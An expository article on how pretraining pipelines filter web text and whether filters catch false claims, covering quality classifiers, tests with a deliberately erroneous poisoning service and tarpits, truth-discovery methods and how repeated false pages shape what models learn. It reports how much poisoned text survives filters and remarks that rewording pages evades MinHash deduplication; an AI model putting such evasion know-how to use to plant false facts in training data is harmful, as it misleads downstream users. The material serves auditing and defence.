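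| At least two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with" | Gopher | 6 |
| Fewer than one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words | Gopher | None |
| No two-word phrase that accounts for more than 20% of the text | Gopher | No phrase occurs twice |

The page passes all of the rules. If Marlowe's real net worth is $1 million, a correct version of the page would have a 1 in place of the 4. That change would not affect any of the values in the table, so the correct version would pass too.

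The rules do catch some broken templates. C4's filter discarded every page with a curly bracket, because curly brackets usually come from computer code. That rule would remove the live page whose heading still shows "{Celebrity |Famous |}%title%", but not the pages of a publisher whose script works.

### Perplexity

CCNet, a pipeline that Facebook researchers published in 2019, compared each page with Wikipedia. The researchers trained a simple language model on Wikipedia in each language and used it to calculate the page's perplexity,

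$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens on the page and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after the ones before it. Text that resembles Wikipedia has a low perplexity. CCNet divided the pages in each language into three equal groups by perplexity, and corpus builders could then choose which groups to keep.

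A page that imitates an encyclopedia entry tends to do well on this test. A false figure hardly affects the page's perplexity, because it is only one token among many. Suppose the correct version of Marlowe's page has 80 tokens and a perplexity of 42. Even if the model assigns the true amount ten times the probability of the false one, the false version's perplexity is 42 × 10^(1/80), or about 43.2. Most recent pipelines use trained classifiers instead of perplexity.

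### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns to tell examples of good text from other text, so the choice of examples largely determines what it keeps. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI used Wikipedia, books and web pages that Reddit users had linked to as good examples, and unfiltered Common Crawl pages as the contrast. The classifier gave each page a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and the software kept the page with probability

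$$P(\text{keep}) = (2-s)^{-9}.$$

A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42% chance of staying, while one with a score of 0.5 had a 2.6% chance. Even a page with a score of 0 had a 1 in 512 chance, so the filter let in a little text unlike the examples.

Newer classifiers use different examples:

| Corpus | Text that the classifier favours | What the builders kept |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM (2024) | Synthetic answers to instructions, and popular explanations from Reddit | About the top 10% |
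| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Pages that a language model rated as educational | Pages with a score of at least 3 out of 5, also about 10% |
| Nemotron-CC (2025) | Pages that any one of three classifiers rates highly | All five quality levels |
| Dolma 3 (2025) | DCLM's examples plus two collections of chatbot conversations | 3.15 of 9.67 billion web pages |

None of these sets of examples is a collection of checked facts. DCLM's classifier learned from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset, and from Reddit's ExplainLikeImFive forum. DCLM's builders used the forum's highest-voted answers, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Votes show that readers liked an explanation, but a popular explanation can still be wrong. Because OpenHermes is synthetic, the classifier may well prefer pages that sound as if a language model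 wrote them.

DCLM and Dolma 3 use fastText, a lightweight classifier that averages numerical representations of a page's words and short phrases and computes a score from the average. If the classifier uses single words and pairs, it averages 129 of them for Marlowe's page, and changing the amount stated on the page changes three. This may shift the score slightly, but nothing in the training examples would make it shift in favour of the true figure.

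FineWeb-Edu's classifier would probably reject both Marlowe's page and a correct version of it, because a singer's fortune isn't very educational. A false page about chemistry, written like a textbook, could score much higher. The underlying model also takes at most 512 tokens of input, so a false claim past that point normally doesn't affect the score.

In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested how much presentation alone can change these scores. They had a language model restyle 100,000 web pages while keeping the information, then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two from Nemotron-CC. The restyled versions scored higher on average with all three classifiers. Roughly 5% to 7% of the pages scored 2 or lower originally but met the usual threshold of 3 after restyling.

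The language model that labels the training examples may contribute to the problem. People who rated 100 of the pages by the same criteria scored them 0.77 points lower on average than the model did. But these were the pages whose scores changed most with restyling, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary pages.

*Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2025) combines three classifiers. Each sorts all documents into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19, and a document's final score is the highest of its three group numbers. A false page therefore reaches the top level if just one classifier puts it in group 19. That level holds 12.6% of the tokens, although each classifier puts only about 5% of documents in its top group. The three top groups would hold about 15% of documents if they didn't overlap at all, so the classifiers seem to pick quite different documents as the best.

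Su and colleagues kept text from every level and controlled how often the model saw it during training, an approach that has become common. For Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues divided web pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, then repeated text from the better tiers. They ranked pages only against others on the same topic, so a fluent but false biography doesn't have to outscore a chemistry lesson to reach a high tier. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar system with 20 tiers. In such a corpus, if the classifier scores a false page too highly, the model may train on it several times.

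### A test with deliberate errors

In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how published pipelines handle text with known errors. They studied Poison Fountain, a service that opponents of AI set up to feed crawlers newly generated text and code with deliberate mistakes.

The team collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and three people checked a sample of 322 for false statements, broken logic, and nonexistent or misused programming functions. They found at least one defect in 109 of 164 code documents (66.5%) and 110 of 158 prose documents (69.6%). One sports report described a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist.

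The code went through the curation pipeline of StarCoder2, a family of code models. The pipeline removes near-duplicates, automatically generated files, and files with features such as very long lines. It kept 93.6% of the service's code and 95.0% of real code from GitHub. With samples of about 1,000 and 2,000 files, chance could easily produce a difference that small. Of the checked code it kept, 65.2% was defective, almost the same share as before filtering, so the pipeline barely separated working code from broken code.

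The 93.6% figure does not carry over to prose. There the result depended heavily on the pipeline:

| Text | C4 | FineWeb | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose from the poisoning service | 50.8% | 13.0% | 0.1% |
| Random Common Crawl pages, all languages | 15.3% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 55.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The random pages had a low survival rate partly because only 28.1% were in English. Of those that passed the language filter, C4's pipeline kept 46.8% and FineWeb's kept 33.2%. The service's prose was therefore slightly more likely than ordinary English pages to survive C4's pipeline and much less likely to survive FineWeb's.

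FineWeb removed these documents because of their numbers and symbols, not their errors. Most of the service's prose imitates technical documentation, which is full of both, and 97.2% of the removals came from Gopher's rule that most words must contain a letter. The same rule removed nearly all of the real documentation. Of the 158 prose documents that people had checked, FineWeb's pipeline kept 27, of which 23 (85%) were defective, compared with 70% before filtering. The sample is too small to show that the pipeline raised the share of defective documents.

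DCLM's 0.1% is no better evidence that a filter detects errors, because the pipeline also removed almost all of the random pages and the real documentation. When Zhang and colleagues applied DCLM's classifier on its own, it accepted 42.6% of the service's prose but only 11.2% of real English pages. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also gave the service's prose a slightly higher average score than text from FineWeb (1.21 against 1.14).

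The researchers also tested crawler tarpits, which trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. The share of these pages that survived FineWeb's pipeline ranged from 0% to 92% depending on small changes in format, even though the kind of text stayed the same. An auditor who tests a filter with pages in only one format could therefore get a very misleading result.

Some of this material is already in public archives. In six Common Crawl crawls from 2026, the team found 564 distinct generated documents, but only 14 came from the poisoning service. The other 550 came from two tarpits, whose text is mostly nonsense and much less likely to mislead a model about a particular fact. All three sources were sites run by the tools' developers, so the count is little evidence of how widely others have deployed them.

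The team then searched two of FineWeb's 2025 crawls and found one maze page. The crawl with that page had 34 captures from the same maze. FineWeb's pipeline kept about 3% of such pages in the team's test, so about one of the 34 should have survived. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on any of this material or test the private filters of AI companies.

### How to test a filter

An auditor can run a similar test on their own pipeline by adding pages whose accuracy they know:

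1. Choose several hundred templates that resemble real ones, in varied formats and on varied subjects.
2. Write two versions of a page from each template, one true and one false, that differ only in the claim.
3. Put the true versions into one copy of a raw sample of the corpus and the false versions into another, as complete HTML pages with addresses.
4. Run both copies through the whole pipeline and record which pages remain after each step.
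5. Compare the survival rates, then delete the test pages so that no model trains on them.

Two copies are necessary because the paired pages are near-duplicates, and deduplication software would often delete one page of a pair. Recording every step also matters because, in Zhang and colleagues' test, the final figure for DCLM did not show that its classifier favoured the defective prose.

Suppose that an auditor tests 1,000 pairs and gets this result:

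| | True version kept | True version removed |
|---|---|---|
| False version kept | 400 | 25 |
| False version removed | 15 | 560 |

The survival rate is 42.5% for false pages and 41.5% for true ones. Only the 40 pairs with different outcomes contribute to the difference, and its 95% margin is

$$\frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs, and $b$ and $c$ are the two kinds of pairs with different outcomes, here 25 and 15. This gives 1.2 percentage points either way, so the test found no clear preference. With 1,000 true pages and 1,000 unrelated false ones, the margin would have been about 4.3 points.

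Zhang and colleagues made this kind of comparison using examples from three published poisoning attacks, each paired with its clean original. Survival rates for the poisoned and clean versions never differed by more than 6.4 points, and in some tests the poisoned versions survived more often than the clean ones.

Paired pages show whether a filter responds to the claim itself, but not whether it removes false pages for other reasons. For example, real publishers of false pages may write worse than honest ones, in which case a filter for bad writing would remove more of the false pages. To find out, the auditor also needs a sample of real pages whose claims have been checked, and should compare how often the accurate and inaccurate ones pass the filter.

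A rougher method is to compare the share of bad pages before and after filtering. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o label a million pages from each of Common Crawl and two filtered datasets, C4 and FineWeb. Their category of harmful ideological content, which includes health disinformation, pseudoscience and political radicalisation, made up 0.24% of Common Crawl, 0.5% of C4 and 0.6% of FineWeb. If the three samples were otherwise comparable, such pages would have been more than twice as likely as others to pass the filters.

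They are not fully comparable, since C4 comes from a single crawl in 2019. The labels are also imperfect, as GPT-4o found only 57% of the pages that experts had placed in this category in a test set. But the direction of the result makes sense. Mendu and colleagues note that quality filters remove many shopping pages, which leaves a larger share of pages on news, health and politics, where most misinformation appears.

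### What benchmark gains show

Builders usually choose a filter by training a model on its output and giving the model standard tests. The gains can be large. Su and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each, with 73% of the text from the corpus under test. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on academic and professional subjects, the models scored 42.9 when trained on FineWeb-Edu, 53.4 on DCLM, and 59.0 on the best part of Nemotron-CC. Filtering doesn't explain all of Nemotron-CC's gain over DCLM, because nearly half of the Nemotron-CC text was synthetic, including questions with answers.

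A higher MMLU score is some evidence about a corpus's accuracy, because a model trained on a corpus full of false chemistry would probably do worse on chemistry questions. But MMLU covers well-known facts that many pages repeat, and it has no questions about Edda Marlowe. A filter can raise the score by replacing advertisements with textbook-like pages while the share of false biographies stays the same.

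The filters are also not independent of the tests. Su and colleagues defined their five quality levels by how much each group of documents improved a model's results on nine tasks. *FLUX* (2026) describes a pipeline with a classifier that goes further and measures quality as similarity to benchmark examples. With that classifier alongside DCLM's, the pipeline kept 50 billion tokens of a late-2025 crawl instead of 40 billion. The resulting model performed better at what the benchmarks measure, but the builders had selected the text for that purpose.

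Some of the gain may come from test questions that have leaked onto the web. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of English and French models, reports hiding 35 benchmark samples in a large collection of documents and ranking everything with four classifiers. It concludes that a classifier's training can strongly influence how much benchmark material ends up in a corpus. Gaperon's own classifier is unusual in that accuracy was one of the criteria for its training labels. But a classifier given only a page's text can learn at most what accurate pages tend to look like.

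Gururangan and colleagues tested the GPT-3 filter more directly in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and found that its quality scores did not correspond to factual accuracy.

### What filters remove by mistake

A timetable row such as "Halifax 08:15 09:40 10:55" has a letter in only one of its four words. A page of such rows would fail Gopher's 80% rule even if every time were correct, while Marlowe's page passes with 95%. The rule had a similar effect on the real technical documentation in Zhang and colleagues' test.

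Su and colleagues found that the usual text rules and a perplexity filter together removed 18.1% of the tokens that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, so they applied those filters only to text with low classifier scores. However, the 18.1% represents a loss of good text only if the classifier's ratings are right. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz found that the classifier favours some subjects, such as science, so a corpus filtered with it will have fewer accurate pages about other subjects.

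Filters also remove some dialects more than others. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the audit of C4, found that the dataset's list of banned words removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in white-aligned English. Gururangan and colleagues found that a GPT-3-style filter preferred school newspapers from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. Neither difference is obviously related to whether the text is true.

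Filters also differ in which people they remove from a corpus. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, took English pages from an August 2024 crawl and looked for people with an entry in Wikidata, a public database. They grouped the people by gender and by origin, using "post-colonial" for people from formerly colonised countries and related minorities in the West. Then they measured what share of the mentions each filter removed:

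| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Classifier with Wikipedia as its good examples | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Classifier with pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The word list removed mentions of women about twice as often as mentions of men, while the two quality classifiers, built in the style of GPT-3's, did the opposite. Subject matter explains part of this difference, since pornographic actor was the occupation that word lists and toxicity filters removed most often among Western women. The study covers only people with a database entry, so it doesn't measure how the filters treat pages about everyone else.

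These losses did little to make the data safer. Both classifiers kept a larger share of the sentences that the word lists and toxicity filters had marked as harmful than of all sentences. The one based on Wikipedia kept 90.5% of the marked sentences and about 85% of all sentences, while the one based on Reddit links kept 69.3% and 55%, respectively.

Heavy filtering is also a problem for developers with a lot of computing power, who may run out of new text and have to repeat what remains. An auditor can measure how often a filter wrongly removes accurate pages by including some, in several dialects, formats and subjects, in the test for false pages. If a filter keeps 40% of false biographies but only 5% of correct timetables, the builder would do better to change the rule that removes the timetables than to tighten the whole filter.

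## Checking whether a page's claims are true

A quality filter treats the true and false versions of Edda Marlowe's page alike because it uses only the text. To tell them apart, someone has to compare the claims with information from outside the page.

### One claim at a time

The direct procedure has three steps, which Dolezal and colleagues followed with a language model for the first and paid annotators for the rest:

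1. Extract the claims, so that each is a single statement.
2. Search for evidence about each claim.
3. Label each claim as supported, refuted or undecided.

Extracting the claims, the first step, is already practical for a whole corpus. *Co-LMLM* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a large model marks the factual claims in a small set of documents, and small models trained on those labels mark them in the rest. One of the small models also writes a question and answer for each claim, such as "What is Edda Marlowe's net worth?" and "$4 million". The pipeline is designed to let a language model look facts up instead of memorising them, not to check them, so it extracts false claims along with true ones.

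The other steps might go like this for the longer version of Marlowe's page:

| Claim | What a search finds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| She was born on 3 May 1974 | The same date in a reliable database | Supported |
| She has a net worth of $4 million | Three similar pages with the same figure and no source | Undecided |
| Most of her income comes from music | An interview in which she says she lives mainly from teaching | Refuted |
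| She owns a house near the coast | Nothing | Undecided |

A person's net worth is the easiest claim for a checker to get wrong. A search for an obscure person's net worth tends to return pages like the one being checked, as Matthew Dicks found when he looked up his own. A checker that only counted agreeing results would label the figure as supported.

Judging a page by its share of supported claims is also risky. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite accurate news articles to make them misleading, then checked the rewritten articles with an agent that searched the web. With one rewriting method, the agent still found support for 82.7% of the claims, compared with about 96% for the original articles.

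### The cost of checking a billion pages

Huang and colleagues also estimated what their agent cost to run. They assumed 2.5 cents per web search and the prices of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. If web pages took as much work as their articles, a billion pages would cost about $179 million:

| | One page | A billion pages |
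|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.40 cents | $64 million |
| Web searches (about 4.6 per page) | 11.46 cents | $115 million |
| Total | 17.86 cents | $179 million |

Even if the model were free, the searches would cost $115 million. A builder could avoid the search fees by searching a stored copy of the web, but that copy would contain the doubtful pages too.

Labelling pages without looking anything up costs far less than looking up their claims. *propella-1* (2026) reports that 3,936 GPUs labelled about 500 million documents with 18 properties each in roughly 3.5 hours. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a billion documents would cost about $55,000. The smaller model in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) handles 70 requests per second on each GPU, which would reduce the cost to about $8,000 if each document needs one request.

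A model could judge accuracy from memory at a similar price, and its judgments can reveal differences between sources of text. For example, the error rate that Yang's judge found in synthetic documents fell from 15.09% to 8.65% when the generator had trained on more data. But a model has no basis for judging how wealthy someone is if it knows nothing about them.

### Estimating the accuracy of whole sites

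Another approach is to estimate how reliable each site is. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) developed a way to do this at Google without having people check the pages. They reasoned that a site is probably accurate if its claims are correct, and that a claim is probably correct if accurate sites make it. Since each estimate depends on the other, the software starts by assuming that every site is right 80% of the time and then updates the two estimates in turn.

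Let $A_w$ be the accuracy of site $w$, and suppose that a question has one true answer and $n$ equally likely false ones. The site gives the true answer with probability $A_w$ and any particular false one with probability $(1-A_w)/n$. If the sites are independent, the probability that answer $v$ is true is

$$P(v) = \frac{\prod_{w \in S(v)} \frac{nA_w}{1-A_w}}{\sum_{v'} \prod_{w \in S(v')} \frac{nA_w}{1-A_w}},$$

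where $S(v)$ is the set of sites that give answer $v$, and the product is 1 for an answer that no site gives. The software then updates each site's accuracy to the average probability of its answers,

$$A_w = \frac{\sum_v c_{wv}\,P(v)}{\sum_v c_{wv}},$$

where the sum covers all the site's answers to all questions, and $c_{wv}$ is the probability that the site really states $v$.

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which three sites list the employers of five database researchers, and only site 1 is right about all five.

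| Researcher | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington |

A simple vote on Carey is a three-way tie. But site 1 always has company on the other four researchers, while site 2 is alone once and site 3 twice. With $n = 5$, as in the paper, the formulas gradually turn this into a preference for site 1's answer:

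| Pass | Accuracy of sites 1, 2 and 3 | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.83, 0.65, 0.47 | 59% | 23% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.88, 0.65, 0.41 | 70% | 17% | 7% |
| 8 | 0.97, 0.61, 0.40 | 92% | 4% | 2% |

So far this assumes that the software reads every page correctly, which it often doesn't. The Google team used 16 programs, called extractors, to turn sentences into facts. Each extractor $e$ reports a statement that is on the page with probability $R_e$ and one that isn't with probability $Q_e$. If $\alpha$ is the initial probability that the page makes the statement, the odds after running the extractors are

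$$\frac{c_{wv}}{1-c_{wv}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\prod_{e\ \text{reports}\ v}\frac{R_e}{Q_e}\prod_{e\ \text{does not}}\frac{1-R_e}{1-Q_e}.$$

In the paper's example, five extractors read eight pages and report Barack Obama's nationality as USA 12 times and Kenya 12 times. Only four of the pages give it as USA and two as Kenya, and most of the reports of Kenya from the other pages come from the two worst extractors. After accounting for this, the model assigns USA a probability of 0.995.

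The full study extracted 2.8 billion facts from more than 2 billion pages, enough to score 119 million pages and 5.6 million sites. The researchers checked ten facts from each of 100 random sites that scored above 0.9. They considered 85 of the sites trustworthy and rejected the others for trivial facts, off-topic facts or extraction mistakes, not for false facts. All 15 gossip sites they looked up scored in the bottom half, although 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank.

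The method has trouble with facts that appear on only one site. For those, the formula for $P(v)$ gives exactly $A_w$, the site's estimated accuracy. Suppose that half of a site's facts are birthdays copied from a reliable database and half are invented fortunes that no other site mentions. The method rates the birthdays as nearly certain, so the site's estimated accuracy rises from 0.8 to 0.9, then 0.95, and approaches 1, as does the probability that the method assigns to the invented fortunes.

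The study's software can avoid this by rating each kind of fact on a site separately. The rating for the fortunes would then stay at its starting value of 0.8, which would mean only that there is no evidence about them.

### A thousand copies are not a thousand witnesses

The formula for $P(v)$ also assumes that sites make mistakes independently, but sites with templated pages often repeat the same ones. A single publisher can put the same list of fortunes on a thousand domains, and many separate publishers can buy the same list.

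Even two copies can make the method rate an inaccurate site above an accurate one. *Data Fusion* adds a fourth site that copies everything from site 3, and a fifth that copies it with one extra mistake. One pass of the same formulas then raises site 3's estimated accuracy to 0.98 and lowers site 1's to 0.42, although site 1 is right about all five researchers and site 3 about only two.

Shared mistakes can help reveal copying between sites, because independent sites often give the same true answer but seldom the same false one. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with sites that list US state capitals. Two unreliable sites both name Atlantic as the capital of New Jersey, which multiplies the odds of copying versus independence by about 49. After five states, on which the sites share three false answers and one true one, the probability that they are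 independent is 0.00004. For two accurate sites that share four true answers, it is 0.79.

The software can then weight each site's vote by how independent the site seems. If copying is certain and copiers take 80% of their facts from others, the original counts as one vote, the first copy adds 0.2, the second adds 0.04, and so on. The original and a thousand copies would together count as about 1.25 votes.

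In the *Data Fusion* study, Dong and colleagues compared ways of working out a book's correct author list from the listings of 877 online bookstores, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote among the stores was right for 71% of the books. Weighting stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, and also accounting for copying between stores raised it to 87%.

Knowledge-Based Trust did not model copying, because comparing every pair of sites takes too much computation at web scale. Its 5.6 million sites form about 16 trillion pairs. Faster methods handle thousands of sites in seconds, but Dong and colleagues considered scaling to billions of web sources an open problem. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) adds that the test for copying doesn't work when sites copy from a good source, because they then share few mistakes.

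Pages from one template usually share their wording, so a corpus builder can also count each cluster of near-duplicates as one source. This would remove many confirmations that only look independent, with little effort. It would miss publishers who bought the same list of fortunes but wrote their own templates.

### Checking a template instead of every page

Because pages from one template tend to be right or wrong together, an auditor can learn a lot about all of them by checking a few. If the auditor checks 20 random pages from a template with many pages and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 14% of the template's pages contain one. For a billion pages from a million templates, checking 20 pages per template would take 20 million checks and cost about $3.6 million at Huang and colleagues' prices, or 2% of the cost of checking every page.

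Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFiltering*, describe a similar procedure for clusters of documents with similar meanings. A language model rates a sample from each cluster. The software keeps the whole cluster if nearly all the sampled documents are good, discards it if nearly all are bad, and otherwise splits it into smaller clusters and samples again. If it discards clusters in which at most a share $\alpha$ of the sample is good, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true share of good documents among everything discarded is at most

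$$\alpha + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1.3K/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $N$ is the sample size per cluster and $K$ is the final number of clusters. This guarantee is demanding. With 10,000 clusters and $\delta = 0.05$, keeping the second term to 0.1 takes about 1,250 documents per cluster. The researchers also rated educational quality, not truth, so their good benchmark results don't show how well the method would find false pages.

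It makes sense to judge each slot in a template separately. Nearly every page in Marlowe's family states a false fortune, but most of the birthdays are right.

Some slot values give themselves away without any outside evidence:

- **Contradictions.** If a person has two birthdays on two pages, or in two crawls of the same page, at least one is wrong.
- **Placeholders.** If 1,000 people's birthdays were spread evenly over 60 years, any given date would be expected to appear about 0.05 times. Fifty people born on 1 January 1970 would almost certainly mean missing data.
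- **Impossible values.** A search phrase can't have a net worth. The Google team used similar rules, such as rejecting an athlete's weight of more than 1,000 pounds, and found violations in 20% of its extracted facts. It attributed these to the extractors, so an auditor should look at the page before blaming the publisher.

These checks need little enough computation to run on every page, but they would miss a plausible figure for someone's fortune if the publisher made it up once and repeated it consistently.

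### Filtering by evidence or by the model's own judgement

*The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) tested whether removing doubtful claims from training text makes a model more accurate. The researchers fine-tuned three chat models of about 7 billion parameters to write biographies, plot summaries and medical definitions. The training text came from either Wikipedia or the model itself.

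One method splits each text into single claims and filters them in one of two ways. The evidence filter keeps a claim if a checking program estimates at least a 50% chance that the relevant Wikipedia article supports it. The other filter is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from a language model's internal activity as the model processes the claim. Another model then joins the remaining claims back into a text.

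This table gives the share of claims that Wikipedia supported when the models wrote about people who were not in the fine-tuning data:

| Fine-tuning text | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 25.5% | 31.6% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 36.2% | 32.9% |
| Wikipedia, filtered with the probe | 66.9% | 42.6% | Probe rejected every claim |
| Model's own text, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 43.3% | 42.2% |
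| Model's own text, filtered with evidence | 69.5% | 57.8% | 60.5% |
| Model's own text, filtered with the probe | 76.6% | 62.1% | 65.9% |

The probe did better than the evidence filter even though the probe kept less accurate text. The same program did the evidence filtering and scored the results, which should have favoured the evidence filter if anything. The researchers suspect that Wikipedia contains many facts the models haven't learned, and that training on them makes a model more likely to make claims about unfamiliar people.

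Part of the gain came from making fewer claims. Mistral's biographies shrank from about 63 claims to about 10, and it declined to answer 29% of the time after training with the probe. Keeping a random subset of claims produced about half of Mistral's total improvement.

The result may not apply to pretraining, because these models had already learned most of their facts, and fine-tuning mainly changed which of those facts they stated. A model at the start of pretraining has learned no facts, so a probe on it could not distinguish true claims from false ones. A builder could use a probe on an older model instead, but it would tend to reject true facts that the older model had never learned, and teaching a model new facts is much of the purpose of pretraining. The probe might also accept a false net worth that appeared on many sites in the older model's training data.

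### Attempts to filter pretraining text by accuracy

No developer appears to have published a pretraining corpus filtered by checking claims against evidence. Mendu and colleagues built a filter that targets misinformation, but it sorts pages by subject and apparent intent. For example, it distinguishes pages that spread health disinformation from pages that report on it. It has no category for ordinary factual errors, such as a wrong birthday.

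*AutoData* (Meng, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is that year's closest attempt to check whether pages' claims are true. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash count the incorrect factual claims in some of the 553 million documents in the ClimbMix corpus. AI agents could use these counts, along with features such as length and perplexity, to write programs that select training text. The agents wrote 1,200 programs, and the researchers tested each program by training small models on the text it selected. Neither of the two winning programs used the count of incorrect claims.

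This is weak evidence that accuracy doesn't matter. Only some documents had the counts, so the counts would have been awkward to use. One of the two searches also rewarded models for predicting other text from ClimbMix, including any errors in it. The other used 22 standard tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge, and a model with 125 million parameters would probably have learned few obscure facts from any page, accurate or not.

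## What false pages do to the facts a model learns

Since corpus builders don't check claims against evidence, some false pages end up in training data. One page about Edda Marlowe's fortune probably changes a model very little, but many pages can change it more, depending on how often they repeat a claim and what information other pages contain about the same thing.

### How a model acquires a fact

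In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked step by step how models learn facts. They continued pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, with invented passages mixed into the normal text. One passage describes the "Zorgon-Calidus government" of Mars. Because the passages were fiction, the models could not have learned their claims anywhere else.

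The researchers tracked the probability that models gave to key phrases such as "Zorgon's leadership" in three kinds of test sentence: exact copies from a passage, paraphrases, and sentences that combine information from several parts of it. They trained the models on each passage once, ten times in the same words, or ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between repetitions.

Each showing raised the probability almost immediately, and the gain then faded until the next one. A model therefore learns a fact through many small gains that it partly forgets. If $R(t)$ is the share of the gain that remains $t$ steps after its peak, the fading roughly follows

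$$R(t_1) - R(t_2) \approx a \log\frac{t_2}{t_1},$$

so the model loses as much between steps 100 and 200 as between steps 1,000 and 2,000. A larger $a$ means faster forgetting. These are the values for the model with 7 billion parameters, at two stages of its pretraining:

| Test sentence | 500 billion tokens, same words | 500 billion tokens, different words | 1.5 trillion tokens, same words | 1.5 trillion tokens, different words |
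|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrase | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Combined information | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |

Identical copies produced larger gains than paraphrases at first, even on paraphrased test sentences. But the model forgot them faster, and after 2,000 steps the two had reached a similar level. Chang and colleagues suggest that this faster forgetting helps explain why removing duplicates improves models, though the difference was fairly small and had mostly disappeared at the later stage. For templated pages, this suggests that a publisher can teach a model a claim roughly as well by having a language model reword every page as by repeating the claim word for word, while also evading MinHash.

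The fading may also limit what a model can learn. If the gap between two encounters with a fact is long enough, the model loses everything it gained from the first before it reaches the second, and further training at that rate never teaches it the fact. Chang and colleagues call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. They estimated it by extending their forgetting curves, so its exact value is uncertain. A fortune that appears on one page probably comes up too rarely to be learned, but one that "many, many websites" repeat, like Matthew Dicks's, may come up often enough.

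The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each showing than one with 1 billion parameters. Today's largest models may therefore need fewer repetitions.

### Falsehoods that many people believe

Popular misconceptions are among the false claims that web pages repeat most. The 817 questions in TruthfulQA cover 38 categories and were written to elicit imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model's training text makes likely. One question asks whether coughing can effectively stop a heart attack, and GPT-3 answered that coughing can help.

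The best combination of model and prompt in the 2021 study was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The test counts "No comment" as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. Lin and colleagues suggest this is because larger models are better at predicting human text, including its misconceptions. The test was somewhat biased against the largest GPT-3, because the researchers kept 437 of the questions after discarding others that this model consistently answered correctly. But two other results support their explanation. The pattern also appeared in other model families, and larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with the same sentence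 structure.

Models released soon afterwards, including DeepMind's Gopher and OpenAI's InstructGPT, scored higher, but the best of them still scored far below the person. A high score from a current model would be hard to interpret, because the questions and reference answers have been public since 2021 and may be in its training data.

### When right and wrong answers compete

Nobody knows exactly how often GPT-3's training data contained each misconception or its correction. Krestnikov controlled these frequencies by building a corpus of 5,000 mathematics problems and training small models on it from scratch. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. The errors are random in one version of the corpus and coherent in the other, where a single false rule produces all the wrong answers to problems of the same type.

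The main measure is the share of probability that a model gives to the correct answer,

$$s = \frac{c}{c + f_1 + f_2 + \cdots + f_n},$$

where $c$ is the probability of the correct answer, and $f_1$ to $f_n$ are the probabilities of all the wrong answers that the software could have produced for that problem. With random errors there are 12 of these on average. Since each problem has one correct and one incorrect solution, a model that simply reproduces the frequencies in its training data scores exactly 50%.

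| Parameters | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against a coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

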